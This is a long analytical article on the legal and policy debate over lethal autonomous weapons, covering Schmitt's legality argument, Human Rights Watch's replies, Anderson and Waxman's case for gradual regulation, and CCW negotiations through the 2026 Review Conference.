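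Two bodies that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and law went into more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). They argued that responsibility shifts to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, leaving no gap. A commander who knowingly accepts a substantial risk of a war crime is reckless, and national courts can punish recklessness. The International Criminal Court probably cannot, because most scholars think its statute excludes recklessness. The advisers also ruled out treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate, since nobody can punish a machine.

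At the 2014 Meeting of Experts, the German law professor Thilo Marauhn also treated the launch as the decisive moment for responsibility. Sharkey's committee objected that this makes the launch sound like the final decision, although an autonomous weapon still has to select targets afterwards. The lawyers' answer works for harm that the person launching the weapon could foresee. For other harm, it may leave nobody to punish, as already happens when an ordinary missile goes astray. The Dutch advisers accepted that the risk of failure grows as weapons become more complex.

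### The legal panel of May 2014

Schmitt did not speak at that meeting, but other speakers shared his conclusion. Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli opened the legal session on 14 May, and a Pakistani delegate remarked on their "unanimous view" that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. Pakistan wanted a ban and, according to Wareham, called the weapon "a killing machine" and found it "highly debatable" to apply the same legal principles to it as to weapons that humans use.

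Germany said it challenged the panel because an army may not use even a lawful weapon in a way that violates the key principles of IHL, a distinction Schmitt himself draws. The Dutch delegation agreed that the weapons were "probably" not inherently illegal and stressed that they must be predictable. Sweden said the law effectively ruled out their use at that stage, though technology might change this. Schmitt could have accepted that as well, since the rules on use might prohibit nearly every use of a primitive weapon without making the weapon itself unlawful.

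The United Kingdom described a case similar to the desert example, saying it could imagine lawful use where no civilians were present and there was a high level of human oversight. Israel suggested that operators could simplify a weapon's surroundings by limiting its territory, targets and tasks. The Red Cross asked the panel to clarify whether they meant that the weapons were not illegal in all circumstances. The question mattered because "not inherently illegal" could describe a weapon that is lawful in most battles or only in an empty desert.

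### Docherty's reply

Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch, answered the panel on 15 May in the organization's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. She objected that arguments about narrow lawful uses assume that armies will always obey the law. She said that some armies have little regard for it, and that others usually comply but might be tempted to break it in dire circumstances once they had the weapons.

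The risk that an army will take a weapon that is lawful in the desert and use it in cities does not refute Schmitt's reading of the law, because armies can misuse any weapon. It is a much stronger argument for a new treaty, and Schmitt's own example supports it, since Iraq could have used its missile lawfully in the desert but fired it at cities. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop, because enemies can jam the link to a remotely operated aircraft and combat may become too fast for people. An army under such pressure would have reason to use a weapon meant for the desert in other places.

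Docherty's other main objection was that someone must judge proportionality at the time of the attack, not when the commander deploys the robot, and by then there is no human in the loop. Schmitt's scheme relies on judgements that people make beforehand. If launching the drone is the attack, its commander can weigh the expected harm before launching it, but if each strike is a separate attack, no human weighs the harm expected from each one.

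Additional Protocol I gives Docherty some support here, because it requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm will be excessive. Schmitt said this duty applies fully to autonomous weapons, but he did not explain who would cancel an attack that nobody was watching. The United States suggested in its 2017 paper that operators might be able to monitor a weapon and stop it if circumstances changed. They could not do so once an enemy had cut the communications link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for that situation.

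### The dispute over the Martens Clause

Docherty also appealed to the Martens Clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock between the great powers and smaller states over how much authority an occupying army should have over the population.

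Lawyers disagree about whether there is any gap for the clause to fill. Schmitt wrote that treaties and custom now cover weapons so thoroughly that a future weapon is very unlikely to comply with all the other rules and still violate the clause. Human Rights Watch replied that existing law covers autonomous weapons only in general terms, because its drafters could not have foreseen them. By that reasoning, almost every new technology would open a gap in the law.

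They also disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself. At the 2014 meeting, Melzer said the clause is not a binding rule, though he accepted public conscience as an ethical consideration. Waxman said it imposes no additional requirements. The United States held that it only restates customary principles, and warned that otherwise the law would change every time public opinion did. The Red Cross answered that the International Court of Justice had called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Schmitt's article had quoted the same passage but drawn no prohibition from it.

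Docherty argued that autonomous weapons threatened to breach both parts of the clause, because a machine cannot feel compassion and the prospect of letting it decide who dies "shocks the conscience of many". Human Rights Watch added in 2018 that the clause lists humanity and public conscience separately from custom, so the American reading makes those words redundant. This is a good argument against the American reading, but it does not show that the clause bans anything. The words would also serve a purpose as guides for interpreting doubtful rules, which is how the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese used them. The Red Cross took the clause more seriously than the United States did, but it acknowledged in 2018 that there is a debate over whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline, and it did not go so far as to say that the clause outlaws autonomous weapons.

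### Why a lawful weapon can still be banned

Docherty said that concern about the Martens Clause had largely driven the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. If so, the clause worked by leading states to write a treaty, which they can do whether or not a weapon is already unlawful. They wrote another in 1997, the Mine Ban Treaty, which outlawed anti-personnel mines that the CCW only restricted. Belarus argued in Geneva that if existing law were enough, one could disband the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties.

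Docherty had practical reasons for wanting new law. A treaty could cover development and production as well as use. A clear prohibition would also be easier to enforce and would stigmatise the weapon even among states that did not join the treaty.

Schmitt argued against a ban on policy grounds, separately from his legal analysis. He thought it too early to judge weapons that did not yet exist, and feared that a ban might deprive commanders of a means of sparing civilians. He granted that nobody could yet say whether autonomous weapons would be less harmful than others. He also dismissed the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states could still use lasers that blind temporarily and so had given up little. These are forecasts and judgements about a ban's drawbacks, and his legal analysis gives them no support. Schmitt also thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider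 a ban until the weapons were better understood, but fifteen months later five states called for one in Geneva.

### Official papers from 2015 to 2019

The 2015 Dutch report agrees closely with Schmitt on the law. The Dutch advisers saw "no reason to assume" that autonomous weapons would by definition fall under an existing prohibition, and they separated unlawful use from unlawful weapons, as he did. Their chapters on weapons law and accountability cite Melzer but not Schmitt. One member of the drafting committee, Terry Gill, had co-edited a 2010 handbook to which Schmitt contributed, so he must have known Schmitt's work, but that does not show that the committee took its conclusion from Schmitt. The report's first footnote cites Anderson and Waxman, with their co-author Daniel Reisner, beside a remark that civilian technologies usually come before military ones.

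The Dutch advisers also endorsed the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, though they applied it to the whole process of planning an attack and not only to the moment of firing. They expected that people would have to make judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions for at least another ten years. They therefore agreed with Schmitt about the law but wanted more human control than he had asked for.

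The United States stated in its 2017 paper that the use of autonomy in weapons "is not illegal per se". The paper names no scholar. Its main argument, which is simpler than Schmitt's, is that the law imposes duties on people, so a weapon need not determine whether its target is lawful or whether an attack is proportionate, and that nobody has ever required this of homing missiles. If that is right, Schmitt's algorithms for weighing military advantage are unnecessary. The United States also called legal reviews of weapons a "best practice", whereas Schmitt considered reviewing new weapons a customary obligation.

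American officials could have drawn the distinction between weapons and their use without Schmitt. He quoted Air Force rules from 2011 that already instructed reviewers to ask whether a weapon causes superfluous injury and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective. The most likely explanation for the resemblance between his argument and theirs is that he and the government's lawyers drew on the same body of American military law.

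The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) calls existing law a "comprehensive framework" and applies it to three situations. In one, a missile guides itself to a target the operator has chosen. In another, sensors help the operator choose. In the third, which is disputed, a weapon attacks targets the commander did not know about when switching it on. The paper compares this to laying anti-tank mines at a mountain pass, which can be lawful even though nobody knows which tank will set them off.

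The comparison fits the imaginary drone well, except that a mine stays where soldiers put it. A commander can survey a pass and post warnings there, but he will know less about the whole region a drone searches. The United States partly addressed this by recommending warnings, monitoring and self-deactivation. It added that the law might even favour an autonomous weapon as a precaution if it was more discriminate than a minefield or an artillery barrage.

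### A restatement in 2025

Schmitt's influence is easier to document among scholars. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, cited Schmitt's article as an early version of a similar argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025. Wood wrote that critics had been careful for a time to separate weapons from their uses, but had begun to confuse them again within a few years.

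Wood went further than Schmitt by arguing that it could be unlawful to choose a bomb over a small armed drone. He imagined an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, where an attack could kill up to twenty civilians and still be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concluded that the attacker may use the drone but not the bomb.

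The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answered that only people can carry out an attack in the legal sense, so the human attacks the command centre and the drone merely executes a process.

On Wood's numbers it is hard to prefer the bomb. But soldiers who stormed the same building would have to judge each person before they fired, and one who shot a cleaner without looking properly might be guilty of a crime. Wood's legal answer awkwardly lets a single decision to launch the drone replace all of those judgements. This is lawful only if the whole deployment counts as one attack, which Docherty had denied in 2014.

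## Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman's case for gradual regulation

Anderson and Waxman agreed with Schmitt that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. But states can outlaw lawful weapons, so in their 2013 Hoover paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they argued that a ban would be bad policy. They thought nobody could define what it would cover, the most dangerous states would ignore it, and it might cost civilian lives. They also rejected the advice to wait until the weapons existed, arguing that governments should start developing standards at once because engineers were already making design choices that would be hard to undo.

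### The argument against a ban

Anderson and Waxman expected armies to reach autonomy by small steps. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of infantry who are securing a town. Its development might go like this:

1. The robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a human operator, who decides whether to fire.
2. The robot starts an attack itself, and the operator can only veto it.
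3. The robot fires without asking, unless it expects civilian harm above a set level.
4. Because an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, the army cuts the link and leaves the robot to its own programming.

An army could have a sensible reason for each step, and Anderson and Waxman concluded that states would never agree on which one to prohibit.

This overstates the problem of definition. Under the Pentagon's definition, which they used themselves, the robot becomes autonomous at step 2, because it no longer needs approval to attack. Enforcing such a line is much harder than defining it. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) pointed out that engineers who can build a robot with a human veto can probably reprogram it to work without one. The veto may also mean little if the operator lacks the time or training to use it.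 Pentagon officials can apply the definition to their own weapons because they can examine the software and watch the crews, which other parties to a treaty could not do.

Anderson and Waxman also argued that a treaty would do little to restrain the states most likely to build the weapons. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy," they wrote, whereas a lawful weapon for city fighting is hard to make. They imagined someone, perhaps in Russia or China, selling a weapon that shoots at anyone who is firing, regardless of nearby civilians. Law-abiding armies would refuse to use it, but they might need fast, highly automated defences against it.

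History only partly supports this argument. Anderson and Waxman admitted that the ban on poison gas had survived "with very considerable effectiveness", and they had to treat the landmine treaty as an exception. Their own proposal also relies on influencing hostile states, because they expected informal norms to increase the political and diplomatic consequences for adversaries that built or sold unlawful weapons. If an unwritten norm can put pressure on a state that rejects it, a treaty presumably can too.

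Their last argument was that a ban might give up a means of protecting civilians. They especially objected to banning development, because later generations would then never learn what they had lost. In 2014 they and Reisner gave an example from the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's piloted aircraft were reportedly too slow to accurately strike vehicles moving through towns full of civilians. The allies asked the United States for armed drones, which could shorten the time between identifying a target and hitting it, leaving less time for civilians to wander into danger. But those drones had human pilots on the ground, so the example is evidence for the value of speed and precision, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily prevent.

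### Their answers to the main objections

Anderson and Waxman disputed the belief, held by many supporters of a ban, that machines would never be able to follow the laws of war. They argued that research was only a couple of decades old and gave no basis for such a sweeping forecast. The first weapons also did not need to make difficult judgements. An army could program a weapon not to fire, or to ask for approval, if it detected any person within a certain distance of the target. Such a rule is stricter than the law requires and much easier to program than proportionality, but it still depends on sensors that reliably detect people, including those inside buildings.

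Anderson and Waxman found it harder to answer the claim that a machine should never decide to kill, however well it performs, because one either accepts such a principle or does not. They did not accept it, because they thought the moral question was how well a weapon behaves, and that whether a human or a machine controls it is only the "package". In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they conceded that being killed on a machine's decision may diminish a person's dignity, but thought this concern must give way at some point if the machine kills fewer people.

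Anderson and Waxman also predicted that people who came to trust driverless cars and robotic surgery would expect the same technology in war. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but support for binding rules on weapons has grown over the same period. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because regulators can count a car's crashes per mile but nobody has comparable figures for mistakes in battle.

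On accountability, they argued that the laws of war protect people mainly by binding each side as a whole, and that it would be wrong to reject a less harmful weapon just to keep an individual available for punishment. They were harsher about the fear that safer warfare would make leaders more willing to go to war. Refusing to protect soldiers and civilians for that reason, they wrote, amounts to holding them hostage to pressure politicians. That charge is unfair to the critics, who worry about people who would die in wars that might otherwise not happen. Anderson and Waxman's better reply was that the number of wars depends far more on politics and diplomacy than on any type of weapon.

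### The three-tiered proposal

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to set its own standards first and then persuade other countries to adopt them. Lawyers would join weapons projects at the research stage, because a government that has already spent heavily on a design will look for reasons to approve it. The United States would publish its principles and review procedures, and show test results to its allies even if it kept them from the public. These exchanges would lead to a common code of conduct and perhaps eventually to common limits on exports.

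They gave the plan a clearer structure in the 2014 article. Their co-author, Daniel Reisner, had headed the Israel Defense Forces' international law department and by then advised on defence and aerospace at a private law firm. All three tiers were to advance together:

- **International.** States would eventually adopt an instrument confirming that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that the weapons are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could also set out what commanders need to know before using one, or require an override switch, a self-neutralising mechanism or sensors of a certain quality.
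- **National.** Each country would write its own rules on the same subjects, keep sensitive details secret and publish its general policy. The authors' model was Directive 3000.09.
- **Industry and armed forces.** Manufacturers would receive guidance on what they should and should not build, and armed forces would write operating procedures. Lawyers and engineers would turn legal duties into tests that a weapon could pass or fail.

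The international instrument could be a treaty, a CCW protocol or a manual. Anderson and colleagues leaned towards a manual modelled on the *Tallinn Manual*, edited by Schmitt, in which experts convened by a NATO-sponsored centre had set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. But they wanted states to be more directly involved than in that project.

Anderson and Waxman wanted the instrument, whatever its form, to record standards on which states had already converged. They warned that formal negotiations that start too early "lock states into rigid political positions". By 2017 they accepted that good regulation might well eventually need a CCW protocol. They still opposed a ban, but by then they disagreed with governments that wanted a regulatory treaty largely about timing.

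### Waxman in Geneva

Waxman presented the case at the first Meeting of Experts on 14 May 2014. According to Wareham, Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate because existing law already regulated new weapons robustly. He also said a pre-emptive ban might cause moral harm. He instead recommended more transparency and asked states to share their best practices in reviewing weapons.

Anderson criticised meaningful human control, the standard that a human must exercise real control over each attack, because it could call many existing systems into doubt. For example, in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, Anderson (2016) described the operator's supervision of ship defences as more "decorative" than real, since missiles arrive faster than a person can think. A strict version of the standard might therefore forbid a system that protects a ship's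 crew and endangers few civilians. Supporters could exempt missile defences, but they would then have to explain why human control matters in some attacks and not in others.

Most of the states that spoke at the meeting nevertheless stressed meaningful human control. The British delegation said it was committed to such control over all weapons. In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman attributed the phrase's popularity to its ambiguity. They wrote that the United States could say its weapons already met the standard, campaigners could say no autonomous weapon ever would, and other countries could endorse it while secretly developing autonomous weapons.

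Waxman's practical suggestions received more support. After the panel had spoken, Switzerland recommended discussing legal reviews and transparency, and the Netherlands supported a discussion of transparency. This is the clearest sign that anyone there took up part of his programme, although the Dutch may have been responding to the Swiss. India asked whether reviews would be enough, because states had agreed on Article 36 when humans were central to the use of force.

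### The campaigners' replies

In May 2014, Human Rights Watch answered twelve arguments against a ban in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*. At the Meeting of Experts that month, many speakers cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. Anderson and colleagues noted how narrow the protocol is. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and marking targets. This narrowness helps the campaigners more than Anderson and colleagues allowed, because it means that states can ban one use of a technology without banning the rest. The precedent is less helpful for verification, because a blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas a robot that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may be the same machine with different settings.

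Landmines offer mixed evidence for Docherty's claim that a ban stigmatises a weapon even among states that don't join it. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty but adopted its own limits. Anderson and Waxman cited these as an example of good national policy, but a campaigner could just as well attribute them to the stigma. In 2024, however, the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the treaty. The stigma evidently weakens when governments feel threatened, but there is no reason to think an informal code would restrain them better.

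Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, made the most direct reply to the plan for gradual regulation. In a briefing paper for the April 2016 Meeting of Experts, the group welcomed better reviews but argued that they could not replace an international agreement. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review procedure. No international body checks the results, and a state need not tell anyone about a review. Governments also disagree about which law to apply, and only some consider human rights law.

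Article 36 also objected that reviewers assess one weapon at a time, often after a government has decided to buy it. The reviewers are usually a small team of lawyers, who can judge whether a particular robot meets existing rules but have no authority to decide how much control humans should give up over killing. Approving one system makes the next easier to accept, and a country may end up with a policy that nobody openly chose.

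The organisation Article 36 found no evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. Anderson and Waxman had written, citing their own interviews, that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber-weapons more recently. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this, which was much of Article 36's complaint. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged the problem themselves, writing that their proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties" because armed forces prefer to say nothing. They wanted the United States to overcome its habit of secrecy, but could offer no way to make it do so.

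### Anderson's question about cyber-weapons

In his 2016 article, Anderson asked why diplomats were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons, which hardly existed, when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons. He also asked why there was no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign. States had already used cyber-weapons, which were spreading quickly. They threaten power grids and water systems far from any battlefield, and some can copy themselves and escape control.

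He offered several explanations, which he called hypotheses:

- Cyber-weapons are cheap, so many governments have or want them and think carefully about what a treaty would cost them. Advanced autonomous weapons need a large industrial base, so most governments would be restraining somebody else.
- Officials who work with real cyber-weapons know how hard a treaty would be to draft and enforce. A debate about future robots can stay at the level of broad principles.
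- Some Western European governments, secure under American protection, follow whatever cause campaigners choose, and Human Rights Watch happened to choose robots.

The list leaves out the campaigners' own reason, that a machine should not choose whom to kill. Malicious software that shuts down a power station may be more destructive than an armed robot, but that objection does not apply to it in the same way. Anderson explained earlier in the article why he rejected the objection, but other people may still have acted on it.

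His point about cost has also held up poorly. He expected autonomous weapons to require the kind of industry that builds large military drones such as the Predator, but the quadcopter that reportedly followed a man in Ukraine with no pilot controlling it is a much cheaper kind of machine. However, his division between states that have the technology and states that want to restrain them fits the later negotiations fairly well.

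### From guiding principles to the 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's first agreed texts closely resembled the gradual approach. In November 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and states must determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon. This is close to the minimum that Anderson and colleagues had proposed for an international instrument. The principles do not use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they do require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, whereas the three authors wanted rules that were neutral between human and machine.

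The United States came closer still to their plan in 2023 with its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. They make legally non-binding commitments to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the declaration nor the guiding principles cite Anderson, Waxman or Reisner. American officials did not need their work for these ideas, since Directive 3000.09 already contained rules on testing and training before the Hoover paper appeared.

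Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In April 2016, only fourteen states supported a ban. Halfway through the Review Conference of November 2026, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument may regulate some weapons and ban others. Many governments thus settled on a position between the campaign's original demand and the voluntary standards that Anderson and Waxman preferred.

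The CCW's expert group had adopted elements for a possible instrument that September. Løvold, who favours a treaty, described its report as heavily watered down by the United States and Russia. The conference itself opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, in which Russia held up the agenda. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority backed a slower timetable, but the proposal shrank as the week went on. Løvold recorded these stages:

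| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
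| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to the end to accept the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. Løvold held the United States equally responsible, although his account of the last night gives much more detail about Russian objections. An AFP report, published in The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), also described a majority in favour of a binding agreement and reluctance from countries with the technology, including Russia and the United States. AFP presented the result as a path towards an agreement, whereas Løvold called it a failure. Either description may prove right, because the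 parties left the instrument's legal force undecided.

Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2013 that a treaty would have little appeal for the states most likely to build the weapons, and in 2017 that an early push for one would probably fail. Both predictions have held up so far, but the conference is also evidence against their alternative, which depended on states' views converging over time. Friday's proposal to codify existing law, and to add rules only where appropriate, was close to the international instrument that they and Reisner had suggested. After twelve years of meetings, working papers and voluntary principles, Russia still would not agree to negotiate it.

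The campaigners were right that, with delay, armed forces would deploy the weapons before rules were in place. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that armed forces were already deploying autonomous weapons technology. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman had urged governments to act before designs became hard to change, but in 2016 Anderson called talks connected with a treaty premature "by many years", so a government that followed both pieces of advice had very little time to act.

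Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to make them outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did for landmines. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but it would not bind them unless they joined.
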